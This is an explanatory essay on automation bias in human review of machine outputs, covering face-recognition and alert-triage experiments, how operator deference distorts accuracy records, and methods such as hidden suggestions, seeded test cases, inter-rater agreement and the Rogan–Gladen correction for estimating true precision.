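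The poor system in the last two rows did no measurable harm. Participants apparently noticed that its answers were unreliable, even when the researchers had told them only that it was right on most pairs. This is encouraging, but it depended on conditions that many operators don't have. About half of the answers were wrong, and participants could see many of the errors. An analyst who closes a thousand alerts a day and never learns which dismissals were mistakes has much less evidence for judging whether a system is reliable.

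The experiments support the conclusion that showing someone the machine's answer and asking for a verdict is a poor way to combine human and machine judgment. They provide weaker support for removing people altogether. Reviewers lowered accuracy from the system's 97.6% to 83.5%, so removing them would have reduced errors in these experiments, but the simulated system was given only clear, front-facing photographs and no new kinds of fraud. An organisation that removes its reviewers also loses its source of information about when the system has stopped working.

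### Scores, rankings and lookalikes

Police face-search tools usually return a list of candidates, often with scores. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 American adults compared an image of a robber with three candidates, none of whom was the robber. The candidates were shown with confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, which were unrelated to their faces. On a seven-point similarity scale, participants rated the candidate with the score of 98 at 4.21 on average, compared with 3.58 for 90 and 3.20 for 84.

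This looks like anchoring, but the candidate with 98 always came first in the list, so the order may explain some of it. The higher ratings did not lead to more identifications. Of the 110 people who picked a candidate, about a third chose each one. A second task, with other faces, used biographical details instead of scores, and these clearly affected identifications. Of those who picked someone, 51% chose the man with a supposed record of similar crimes, about twice the share for either of the others. A score can evidently change what people think they see without changing whom they identify, at least in a small experiment with weak lookalikes.

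Research on fingerprint examiners shows the effect of order more directly. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 study in which Dror and colleagues ran database searches and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners, so a print's position was no guide to whether it matched. The examiners still spent more time on the print at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was.

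A search tool also makes the operator's task harder even before the operator sees a score, because it searches a large collection for the strangers who look most like the target. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured this effect using the kind of list that Australian passport staff check for fraud. Commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned eight candidates for each applicant. Half of the lists contained an older picture of the applicant, and participants had 18 seconds to find it or decide that it wasn't there.

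| Group | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% and caught no fraud. The study shows how unreliable verdicts can be when a system selects only the hardest cases. It isn't evidence that operators defer to the system, because it had no comparison without the software and the researchers shuffled the candidates' positions. A file of confirmed and rejected matches from such lists would contain many errors even if operators ignored the system's ranking.

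### Professionals and alert queues

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public with little at stake and little practice, but professionals appear to be susceptible too. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggestions. Their accuracy declined significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) tested forensic decision-makers with background information instead of a machine's answer. Their accuracy fell when the information was misleading, and greater skill at recognising faces did not reduce the effect.

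Operators also have motives that volunteers lack. The EDPS observes that some may hesitate to override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct. An analyst who escalates a harmless alert wastes an hour of a colleague's time, but one who closes an alert that the system rated critical may have to explain a breach. This would make professionals more likely to confirm alerts, while the many false alarms make them more likely to dismiss alerts. Which effect is stronger probably varies by team.

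Findings from face matching may not apply to security operations centres. A face-matching label gives a definite answer, and people have some ability to check it at a glance. An alert about an unusual login has no obvious answer, and the analyst has to gather evidence from several other systems. Analysts might defer to the system more because checking is laborious, or less because the work forces them to think about the case.

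Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, describe studies of how displayed confidence affects analysts' escalation decisions as scant. Their own evaluation involved no analysts. They simulated alert handling on a public collection of network traffic and assumed that a badly designed display would lead analysts to escalate only alerts with a raw score of at least 0.7. For a better display, they assumed that analysts would escalate at the point where the expected costs of the two errors are equal:

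t* = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the escalation threshold t* is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. The simulated analysts with the better display missed fewer attacks, but this was almost inevitable because they escalated at 9% and the others at 70%. The formula is useful for deciding what an analyst should do given a well-calibrated probability, but whether real analysts would do it is still an open question.

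Carragher and Hancock cite a 2021 experiment by Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley on another simulated task, baggage screening. People with an automated aid also fell short of the best performance they could have achieved with it.

### Missing what is rare

Operators who almost never see a real threat become more likely to miss one. Wolfe and colleagues reported this *low-prevalence effect* in 2013 among newly trained airport screeners. A plausible explanation is that people who have checked hundreds of harmless bags need stronger evidence before they call something a threat, and may also stop searching sooner. They should then also raise fewer false alarms.

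Tests with many threats can make operators look better than they are. White and colleagues put the applicant's older picture in half of their lists because they had limited time with the staff. They cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and laboratory work in which people checking identity cards missed more impostors when only 10% of cases were impostors. At the passport office, accuracy on lists that contain the applicant's older picture could therefore be well below 48%.

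In the running example, operators confirm 80% of the real threats that reach them. If a team measured this figure in a test where half of the cases were threats, the true figure might be lower in a queue where only 4.3% are. If it were 60%, operators would confirm 27 threats a day and dismiss 18, which is twice as many dismissed threats as the team expected.

A detector partly counteracts the effect, since one in 23 alerts is a threat, compared with one in 2,000 events overall. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) found that advice from a system helped people detect rare mismatches, although it could also bias them. For events without an alert, the two influences combine, because threats are extremely rare among these events and the lack of an alert suggests that there is nothing to find.

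### What deference does to the record

Suppose that operators confirm a share d of all alerts without judging them and treat the rest as they would have done anyway. Let p be the detector's true precision, s the rate at which operators confirm real threats when they do judge, and f the rate at which they wrongly confirm harmless alerts. The team sees only the share of alerts that operators confirm, which it may take for the detector's precision:

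measured precision = d + (1 − d) × [ps + (1 − p)f]

The first term is the alerts operators confirm unread. The second is the remaining alerts multiplied by the rate at which operators confirm alerts on their own judgement. In the running example, p is 45/1,045, s is 36/45 (80%) and f is 20/1,000 (2%). The expression in square brackets is then 5.4%, the measured precision when nobody defers.

| Deference rate | Measured precision | Confirmations a day | Real threats among them | Share of confirmations that are right |
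|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 56 | 36 | 64% |
| 1% | 6.3% | 66 | 36 | 55% |
| 5% | 10.1% | 105 | 36 | 35% |
| 10% | 14.8% | 155 | 37 | 24% |
| 20% | 24.3% | 254 | 38 | 15% |

At a deference rate of 10%, the detector appears almost three times as precise as before, though its true precision is still 4.3%. Of the 99 extra confirmations, about 98 are harmless events and one is a real threat. Deference distorts the record this much because operators would otherwise have correctly dismissed nearly all of these alerts. If most alerts in the queue were real, the same habit would do little harm to the record.

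A manager would not see the problem in the record, which would show more confirmed threats, fewer apparent false alarms and, if confirming is quicker than investigating, faster work. Investigators who follow up the confirmations would eventually find that three quarters of them were harmless, but the record would show this only if their findings reached whoever keeps it.

Disuse distorts the record in the other direction. If operators close half of the alerts unread and judge the rest as usual, they confirm 28 a day, and measured precision falls to 2.7%. The share of confirmations that are right stays at 64%, so the confirmations don't reveal the problem, but the dismissals now contain 27 real threats instead of nine.

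The two faults can offset each other, so a stable confirmation rate doesn't prove that operators are still judging alerts. Suppose that operators close 50% of alerts unread and confirm another 2.8% unread. They would still record about 56 confirmations a day, the same as a diligent team. But only 18 of those would be real threats, and the share of confirmations that are correct would have fallen from 64% to 33%.

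Deferring to the system when it raises no alert makes audits less accurate. Under the previous section's assumption, auditors recognise 80% of the threats among events that raised no alert. If they can see that the system cleared an event, and in a tenth of cases accept that result without judging the event themselves, they will recognise only 72%. The audit will then underestimate the number of missed threats by 28% instead of 20%.

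All of these figures assume that operators defer equally often on every kind of alert. They probably don't. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, the system's answer had the most influence on the pairs that people found hardest. The formula still shows the direction of the error and its rough size, and a team can reverse it to estimate the deference rate:

d = (m − m₀) ÷ (1 − m₀)

Here m is the share of alerts that operators confirm with the suggestion on screen, and m₀ is the share they confirm without it. A team could measure both by hiding the suggestion on a random half of its alerts. With m at 14.8% and m₀ at 5.4%, the formula gives a deference rate of 10%. A rate that high would be obvious within a few days, but the team would need about two weeks of verdicts to distinguish a rate of 1% from chance. The method measures only the influence of what the team hides. If the team hides the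 score but operators still know that the event raised an alert, deference to the alert itself will affect both halves equally, and the comparison won't detect it.

### Changing what operators see, and when

The obvious remedy is to ask operators for a verdict before they see the system's answer. Stewart and Kukucka recommend a version of this for face searches, though they did not test it. The software would hide its scores until the user had recorded a decision, then reveal them, let the user revise the decision, and record any change. The best evidence for this approach is indirect and comes from *fusion*, in which a person and a machine judge separately and their judgements are then combined in a weighted average. Carragher and Hancock cite work by Phillips and colleagues (2018) in which fusion was more accurate than either the people or the algorithm alone. None of the assisted groups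 in Carragher and Hancock's own study achieved this.

This procedure also resolves the conflict between good decisions and good feedback. The organisation can act on the combined answer, which uses all the information the system has, while engineers learn from the operator's independent first verdict. If two verdicts on every alert would take too long, a random sample would be enough for measurement, and hiding the suggestion on that sample would also give the figure for m₀.

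Alert queues are harder to arrange this way than face searches, because an event's place in the queue already suggests that it is a threat. A team could mix unmarked audited events into the queue. If it added the previous section's 500 events from just below the threshold, operators could no longer assume that the system had flagged everything in the queue. But only about 3.0% of the events (46 of 1,545) would then be real threats, down from 4.3%, which might make the low-prevalence effect slightly worse. The scheme also fails at a school entrance, because everyone there can hear the scanner.

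Hiding scores altogether is simpler than delaying them, and some fingerprint examiners have proposed removing the scores and shuffling the list. But hiding scores loses more of their value. Assistance from a good system raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points in Carragher and Hancock's experiments, and people who never see the system's answers can't benefit from them. A team with more alerts than it can read also needs some ranking to decide where to start.

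The EDPS, by contrast, says that systems should provide confidence scores and a clear rationale so that operators can judge how reliable an output is. The experimental support for this is weak. When Carragher and Hancock added a similarity score to each answer, aided accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 83.5% in their experiment without scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. Telling people the system's overall accuracy made no significant difference either. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, meaningless scores changed how similar the faces appeared. A confidence score helps only if it is well calibrated and the operator knows how to use it. A face-match score of 98 does not mean a 98% chance that the two people are the same.

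Explanations may have the same weakness. Chowdhury and Tanvir cite earlier research in which people misunderstood explanations and trusted a model too much because it seemed easy to interpret, even when its predictions were unreliable. An explanation that lists the evidence, such as the login's location and time, at least gives an analyst something to check. If it only justifies the conclusion, the analyst could defer to the system while believing they had judged the case themselves.

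Training has a mixed record. In White and colleagues' test, specialist examiners scored 21 percentage points higher than ordinary passport staff, but there were only seven specialists, and the study couldn't separate the effects of training, feedback from colleagues and natural talent. Years of employment made no difference in either group, or in the earlier *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), where officers wrongly accepted 14% of "fraudulent" photographs when comparing them with the people in front of them. Individual scores on the candidate lists ranged from 20% to 85%, so selecting staff by test may achieve more than training existing staff.

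Better face matching wouldn't necessarily make people less suggestible, and warnings may not help much either. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports that participants in Fysh and Bindemann's research followed the labels even when told to ignore them. Telling operators about automation bias is easy and probably worthwhile, but an organisation shouldn't count it as a solution.

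Many users of police face-search systems seem to get little training. In 2026 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The respondents were 13% of eligible users and may not be typical, and some of those who recalled no recent training may have trained earlier. The article also reports that roughly a third of officers did not know that a match falls short of the legal standard for identification evidence, but it is unclear whether this figure comes from the survey or from a police inspection published at the same time. The survey results do not measure deference, but they suggest that a face-search operator's training, which the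 government's factsheet presents as part of the safeguard, may be some years old.

American figures are no better. Stewart and Kukucka cite a report finding that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it, and that untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

A lighter workload is a more promising remedy, though the evidence is about the harm pressure does rather than the benefit of removing it. In the 2025 study, people relied more on the system when they had less time. Fysh and Bindemann cite experiments in which people became considerably worse at spotting impostors over a single long session. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, participants became more inclined to answer "same" in the second half, whether or not they had assistance. Shorter shifts and fewer alerts per person should therefore improve verdicts as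 well as morale, and help keep operators from deferring to the system or dismissing alerts unread.

Grouping similar alerts, as DeepCASE does, reduces the analyst's workload and leaves more time for each judgement. But if the analyst simply accepts the system's suggestion for a group, that suggestion becomes the recorded verdict for every alert in it.

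## Recording verdicts and checking their accuracy

A team can learn how often operators defer to the system's suggestion by hiding it on a random half of alerts, but only if the software records which alerts had it hidden. Much of what a team later wants to know about its verdicts depends on details like this, which take almost no effort to save at the time but can't be reconstructed a month later.

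### What a usable record holds

The table shows a record for one invented alert, raised when an employee's account logged in from Spain.

| Field | Entry | What the team can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Dismissed | How often operators confirm alerts |
| Reason | Employee is travelling | Whether the rule was faulty or the activity harmless |
| Evidence seen | Travel calendar, but not the laptop's log | What the operator could have known |
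| Machine's display | Score of 90, shown before the verdict | How much the display sways operators |
| Time taken | 15 seconds | Which alerts operators may be closing unread |
| Version | Model 12, threshold 85 | Which system the verdict concerns |
| Later outcome | Blank until day 12, then "stolen password" | Whether the verdict was right |

The employee really was in Spain, but the login came from someone else's machine, which the laptop's log would have shown. The outcome needs its own field, separate from the operator's verdict. If an investigator changed "dismissed" to "threat" on day 12, the file would be more accurate but would no longer record the operator's mistake, and the team could no longer tell how often its operators are wrong.

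Even large collections of verdicts can lack most of these fields. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) introduced GUIDE, a public data set of a million security incidents, or groups of related alerts, from 6,100 organisations. For each incident, GUIDE gives the grade that the customer's own analysts chose, the detector involved and dozens of details about the evidence. It has no column for the analyst's reason, the time the analyst took or what Microsoft's software recommended, so outsiders can't use it to measure deference to the software. Microsoft disguised identities and blurred timestamps to protect its customers, and it may hold more data than it published.

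When several people act on an alert, the record should also show who has seen the verdict. After the false gun alert at Kenwood High School, Maryland's inspector general for education and the students' lawyer disagreed about whether the principal had missed the cancellation or overridden it. A log of when each person opened the cancellation message could help settle that dispute. It could also have shown staff at the time that nobody at the school had read the message.

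For face searches, Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes keeping the original image and the candidate list, and recording the conditions of the search, the reviewer's judgement and every later step that relied on the match. Without these records, a name can pass from one police file to another until nobody remembers that it began as a computer's suggestion. The article describes Kimberlee Williams, whom police arrested in Oklahoma in 2021 on a Maryland warrant after a face search wrongly linked her to bank fraud. Her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland and spent six months in jail.

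Detailed records have drawbacks. Timing every verdict is a form of workplace monitoring, and analysts who know that managers look for 15-second dismissals can leave tickets open longer to avoid scrutiny. Records about the public are even more sensitive. The Western Australia Police Force, which tested live facial recognition in 2026, deleted biometric data after each deployment and kept details of alerts only where an investigation or complaint required them, according to its *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. This protects passers-by but prevents anyone from rechecking most of the alerts later. One compromise would be to keep a small random sample of alerts for review, with a fixed date for deletion.

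### Splitting "false positive" in two

In GUIDE, analysts grade incidents as *true positives* (real threats), *false positives* (mistaken detections) or *benign positives* (accurate detections of harmless or merely informative activity). Across 12 regions, they graded 19% of incidents as true positives, 35% as false positives and 46% as benign positives.

Precision on these figures is 19% if only real threats count as successes, and 65% if any activity the detectors were built to find counts. Neither number describes a typical queue, because Freitas and Gharib left out ungraded incidents and capped the number of similar ones. If the 980 harmless alerts that operators correctly dismiss in the running example split in GUIDE's proportions, only about 423 would be evidence of a faulty detector, and the other 557 would come from detectors working as intended.

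Benign alerts and false positives need different fixes. Microsoft's instructions for analysts describe the benign kind as "informational, expected activity" and give security tests as an example. Analysts generally want to ignore such an alert but still expect one when a real attacker does the same thing. They generally don't want to see a false positive again. An analyst who marks a security test as a false positive may therefore lead an engineer to weaken a rule that works.

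Analysts may not use the three labels consistently. Freitas and Gharib trained a model to predict analysts' grades, and in the region they examined closely, 81.1% of its errors were mix-ups between benign positives and one of the other labels. They attribute this mainly to the lack of a standard definition, which leads to grading differences between security teams and even within them. The share of benign positives ranged from 28% to 70% between regions. Some of that variation may be real, since regions use different products, but the data can't show how much.

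Vendors also define the terms differently. Barracuda, another security company, tells customers to select "false positive" if the activity did not occur, the alert misinterpreted it, or the alert is unclear about what happened. Its examples include traffic from a suspicious domain that turned out to be normal, which another team might call a benign positive. An engineer who pools verdicts from both products would mix unclear alerts with wrong ones.

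A form could avoid some of this by asking analysts two questions, whether the reported activity happened and whether it was harmful. The software can then work out the label. A "no" to the first question is a false positive, and a "yes" followed by a "no" is a benign positive. Both questions need a "can't tell" option, or unsure analysts will have to answer yes or no.

### What forms and silence do to the record

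Forms can make one verdict more work to record than another. Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend action on immigration cases. According to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained and publicised in 2024, officials have to give a written explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it.

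There is a sensible argument for requiring officials to give reasons only for rejections. Rejections are where the official and the tool disagree, so the reasons for them are the most useful for improving the tool, and explaining every acceptance would take a great deal of time. But the form also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. Because the file contains no reasons for agreement, a reader can't distinguish an official who studied a case before accepting the tool's answer from one who clicked through it.

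If operators in the running example had to spend one minute explaining each dismissal but could confirm an alert with a click, their 989 dismissals would add more than 16 hours of work a day. Some would start confirming doubtful alerts to save time, and the detector's precision would appear to rise. Requiring operators to choose a short reason from a list for every verdict would remove the imbalance. The form could also ask for a written explanation on a random sample of confirmations and dismissals.

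Accuracy figures can also be distorted when a company treats a lack of complaints as confirmation that its alerts were correct. ShotSpotter uses microphones in city streets to detect gunfire and alert the police. Its maker has advertised 97% accuracy, reportedly based on the errors that police customers chose to report. If an officer found nothing at the scene and didn't report an error, the alert would therefore count as accurate.

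For example, suppose the team in the running example reported 3% of its 1,000 daily false alarms to the detector's vendor. The vendor would learn of 30 errors in 1,045 alerts and could claim 97% accuracy, even though the detector's true precision is 4.3%.

Chicago's Office of Inspector General looked at outcomes instead. Its 2021 report covered about 50,000 ShotSpotter alerts over 17 months and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in about 9% of them. This figure is a much better guide to what the alerts achieved for the police, but it doesn't measure the system's precision either, because someone can fire a gun and leave before officers arrive, and officers can overlook a bullet casing in the dark. Treating every alert without evidence as a false alarm would be the opposite mistake to the company's. The true precision is probably between 9% and 97%, and neither record can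 narrow that range much. A city could narrow it by sending investigators to search thoroughly after a random sample of alerts, or by firing test shots at known times to see how many the microphones miss.

Microsoft's alert form makes it easier for engineers to tell an alert that nobody judged from one that an analyst judged harmless. According to Microsoft's documentation, the classification is "Not Set" until somebody changes it, and it is separate from the field that shows whether the alert is new, in progress or resolved. Still, Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that analysts don't grade every type of incident and that this biases their models.

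They also report that 89% of users' responses to the software's recommendations were positive, based on whether users confirmed or dismissed them. Like the 97% for ShotSpotter, this figure covers only people who responded. It also measures acceptance, and users can accept a recommendation that is persuasive but wrong.

### Police searches that leave little trace

In November 2026, the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales (HMICFRS) published a review of retrospective face searches, such as searches of the Police National Database. According to its summary, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, some less experienced investigators did not understand that they must corroborate a possible match through further enquiries. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors also found a small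 number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action as a result.

Inspectors visited only seven forces and the National Crime Agency, so the small number of cases they found doesn't mean the number is small nationally. The forces' own files could not provide a fuller count. Forces often lacked the information to judge how effectively they used face searches or how much the searches helped solve crimes, Biometric Update reports. The inspectorate also could not establish with certainty whether the known bias in the search algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests. With better records, investigators could list the arrests that followed a match and check what happened to each person.

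The campaign group Big Brother Watch goes further, saying police "aren't even logging" their use of face searches. That overstates the problem for some forces, since inspectors praised West Yorkshire Police's case-management software. But even a force that logs every search can't provide feedback unless it can connect searches to their results. Police chiefs nevertheless lowered the match threshold in November 2024 after what the inspectorate called operational feedback.

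Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. Figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council, as LBC reports them, show how few did so:

| Result of the national audit | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the national database | 2 |
| Sent an incomplete return or none | 22 |

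These add up to 43, the number of regional forces in England and Wales, so only 12 demonstrably met the requirement. Some of the 22 may have done the work but not sent in the paperwork.

Even full compliance would reveal little about the smaller forces. Several made fewer than 1,000 requests in a year, so their auditors would examine ten records at most. If all ten were in order, the force could still have faults in about a quarter of its searches. A force with 25,000 requests would audit 250, and a clean result would rule out a fault rate above about 1.2%. A fixed minimum number of records would make more sense for small forces than a fixed percentage. Auditors also need to check whether the match was right, because a properly justified and documented search can still identify the wrong person.

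The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, found similar weaknesses. After auditing five forces, it recommended that they log face searches comprehensively and check accuracy regularly, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. In a separate audit of London's Metropolitan Police, the ICO made three urgent recommendations, all about retrospective searches. Staff told the auditors that they search the national database only when the force's internal system has found no match, but the force had documented this process poorly, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

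An analyst comparing those two searches would need to know which came first. If the internal search resolves the easy cases, only the harder ones reach the national database, and its success rate will look lower than if officers had searched it first.

### Choosing what to divide by

Western Australia's trial of live facial recognition ran from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Cameras on or near marked police vehicles compared passers-by with a list of people whom the police wanted to find. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* gives the results for the first three months, and the police later published totals for the whole trial:

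| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Incorrect alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The police published the percentages of faces and described the final one as evidence of high accuracy. That percentage was calculated correctly, and it matters to the public because it shows how often a scan led to a false alert, which was about once in 153,000 scans. An officer looking at an alert needs to know how often alerts were wrong, which was about one time in 32. That rate is uncertain because there were only nine errors, and the results are consistent with anything from about 1.4% to 5.8%.

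Dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned gives a low error rate for almost any system that rarely raises an alert. If all 292 alerts in Western Australia had been wrong, the error rate by that measure would still have been only 0.02%. Essex Police similarly reported one false match in 383,000 scans, but calculating precision also requires the number of alerts.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia proposed a third denominator, the 122 people arrested. According to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad* (2026), he argued that the error rate will be known only when their cases have gone through court, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. Convictions don't measure whether the camera identified the right person, although waiting for outcomes is reasonable. A camera can correctly recognise a wanted person whom a court later acquits. Most of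 the alerts did not lead to an arrest, and a camera can also correctly find a missing person or a registered sex offender whom police have no reason to arrest.

The police state that officers in the trial review every alert before they take any action, and Commissioner Col Blanch said that each of the incorrect alerts ended in a conversation with the person concerned. If both accounts are right, officers compared the two pictures but did not reject any of the nine wrong matches until they had talked to the person. Those conversations prevented any wrongful arrests. Nine cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they fit the experiments in which people struggled to reject lookalikes that a computer had selected.

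Neither percentage measures recall, because the system saved nothing about people who triggered no alert. The police could measure it by adding volunteers to the list and having them walk past the cameras at random times.

Error rates in cybersecurity can also mislead when they are calculated over all incidents instead of only real threats. Freitas and Gharib call it "rare (2.4%)" for the model to grade a real threat as benign or false. Their results for one region show 220 such mistakes among 9,160 incidents, or 2.4%. But analysts had graded only 1,149 of those incidents as true positives, so the model got 19% of the real threats wrong. A customer deciding whether to rely on the software would want to know the 19% figure.

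### Asking a second person

The most direct way to check verdicts is to have someone else judge the same alerts. The second reviewer must not see the first verdict, and preferably should not see the machine's suggestion either. As the Eurasia Review article points out, a witness who picks a lookalike selected by a computer out of a line-up has not provided independent evidence, because the computer determined whose face the witness saw.

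Raw agreement between reviewers can be deceptively high. Suppose a second operator judges all 1,045 alerts in the running example with the same error rates as the first, and their mistakes are independent. They would agree on about 991 alerts, or 94.9%. But they would agree on 89.9% even if each confirmed 56 alerts chosen at random, because most alerts are harmless and both operators dismiss nearly everything.

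*Cohen's kappa*, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.949 − 0.899) ÷ (1 − 0.899), or about 0.49. Although the operators' raw agreement is 94.9%, they achieve only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

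But kappa measures consistency rather than accuracy, so it can be dangerously misleading when reviewers share a source of error. Suppose the screen highlights a tenth of the alerts and both operators confirm every highlighted alert without judging it. Kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.82, while the share of confirmations that are correct falls from 64% to 24%. A manager who monitored only kappa would conclude that the team had improved. Preventing this shared error is the main reason to hide the machine's display from the second reviewer.

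Kappa also changes with the mix of cases. If half of the alerts were real threats, the same two operators would agree less often, on 82% of alerts, but their kappa would be 0.63. A team therefore can't use kappa to compare reviewers who work on different queues.

When two reviewers disagree, a third can examine the evidence and settle the answer. In the example, this would happen about 54 times a day. The two would also agree on some wrong answers, including about two real threats a day that both would dismiss. That number would be higher if the same threats fool everyone, as seems likely for a well-disguised attack. A third reviewer who sees only disagreements will never find these threats, so the team should also send a random sample of agreements for careful review.

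Teams can collect the settled cases into an *adjudicated set*, which they keep out of training and use to test people and models. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) describes a similar set based on GUIDE. Experts reviewed the full queues of 499 organisations and chose the 20 incidents in each that analysts should look at first, for a total of 9,980. They worked independently of the ranking methods to be tested and adjudicated their disagreements. They also had the full context of each incident, much of which Microsoft removed from the public version. Their choices show which incidents to look at first but not which were real threats, because they chose 20 from every queue regardless of how many real threats it contained.

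Full adjudication is slow, so it suits samples rather than whole queues. The team should also keep the original verdicts alongside the final one. When analysts gave one incident several grades, Freitas and Gharib used the majority grade and broke ties in favour of a true positive. That is a reasonable way to produce a single training label, but storing only that grade would hide which cases people find hard.

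### Testing operators during ordinary work

Seeded cases, or tests with known answers, can measure how well operators do their ordinary work. Airports have long used a version called *threat image projection*. The software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the software reveals that it was a test, and the screener can check the bag again without the inserted image. If the screener misses it, the software reports the miss.

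When an airport hides test threats in bags, it knows the right answer without waiting for a real bomb. Screeners don't know which bags contain tests, so their performance should be close to normal. They also learn of their mistakes immediately, which rarely happens with real threats. Tests also make threats less rare, which may counteract the low-prevalence effect.

A security team could do the same with recordings of old attacks. If it added 20 seeded threats a day to the running example, it would have 600 results after 30 days, enough to estimate to within about three percentage points how often operators confirm real threats. This would add less than 2% to the workload. The team would also need to seed harmless cases, such as old alerts that careful review found harmless, to measure how often operators wrongly confirm an alert.

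Seeded cases have to look ordinary, because analysts learn to spot clues that a case is a test. A replayed attack, for example, may contain an old date or the name of a computer that no longer exists. If analysts normally judge 80% of threats correctly, but recognise half of the seeded threats as tests and confirm them all, they would score 90%. The tests also don't measure how well analysts judge threats that nobody thought to include.

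Tests also must not set off a real response. An airport can tell the screener that a threat was fake as soon as the screener decides, before anyone detains the passenger. A fake gun in a school's camera feed would be much riskier, because one missed message, as at Kenwood, could send armed officers to a classroom. In such a system, the software should prevent the first reviewer from forwarding seeded cases. Engineers also have to mark the tests in the record, or the next model will train on attacks that never took place.

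### Correcting the count

Once a team knows how often its operators make mistakes, it can correct its count of real threats without finding out which verdicts were wrong. The deference formula in the previous section used ps + (1 − p)f for the share of alerts that operators confirm on their own judgement, where p is the detector's true precision, s the share of real threats they confirm and f the share of harmless alerts they wrongly confirm. Setting this equal to q, the share of alerts that the team's record shows as confirmed, and solving for p gives:

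p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the running example, q is 5.4%, s is 80% and f is 2%. The formula gives (5.4% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or 4.3%, which is the detector's true precision.

The result depends heavily on the error rates that the team puts in. The table shows what it would calculate from the same 56 confirmations if it got one of the two rates wrong:

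| Real threats confirmed (s) | Harmless alerts confirmed (f) | Calculated precision |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (correct) | 2% (correct) | 4.3% |
| 95% | 2% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 2% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 3% | 3.1% |

An error of one percentage point in f changes the calculated precision about as much as an error of 15 or 20 points in s, because harmless alerts far outnumber threats. The team therefore needs many more harmless test cases than dangerous ones. If it tested operators on 500 harmless alerts and they wrongly confirmed ten, the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 3.6%. Over that range, the calculated precision falls from about 5.5% to 2.3%. If the team put f above 5.4%, the formula would give a negative precision, so the mistake would be obvious.

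The team must measure both rates under ordinary working conditions, with the usual screen, workload and time pressure. Suppose operators confirm a tenth of their alerts without reading them, which raises q to 14.8%. If the team measured s and f in a quiet room with the system's suggestions hidden, it would still get 80% and 2%, and the formula would give a precision of 16.4%, almost four times the true figure of 4.3%. If the team placed the tests in the ordinary queue instead, operators would confirm some of those unread too. The team would measure confirmation rates of 82% for threats and 11.8% for harmless alerts, and the formula would give the correct precision.

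The formula divides by zero if operators confirm everything or dismiss everything, because s and f are then equal. No other calculation would help, since those verdicts don't distinguish threats from harmless events. The estimate is already very noisy when s and f are close.

One pair of rates may also hide large differences between kinds of alert. Operators might be much better at recognising stolen passwords than data theft, so a change in the mix of attacks would make the old rates wrong. Calculating the rates separately for each kind helps but requires more test cases. A team that can adjudicate a large random sample of alerts every month can measure precision directly from the sample and doesn't need the formula.

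Nor does the correction repair individual verdicts. The 20 harmless events that operators wrongly confirmed are still in the file as threats.

### When people lie

These checks assume that operators' mistakes are honest, but some people who supply feedback want the system to fail. Email services are an obvious target because they let users mark messages as spam or legitimate. In 2018, Elie Bursztein, who led research on abuse at Google, described several large campaigns in which spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate.

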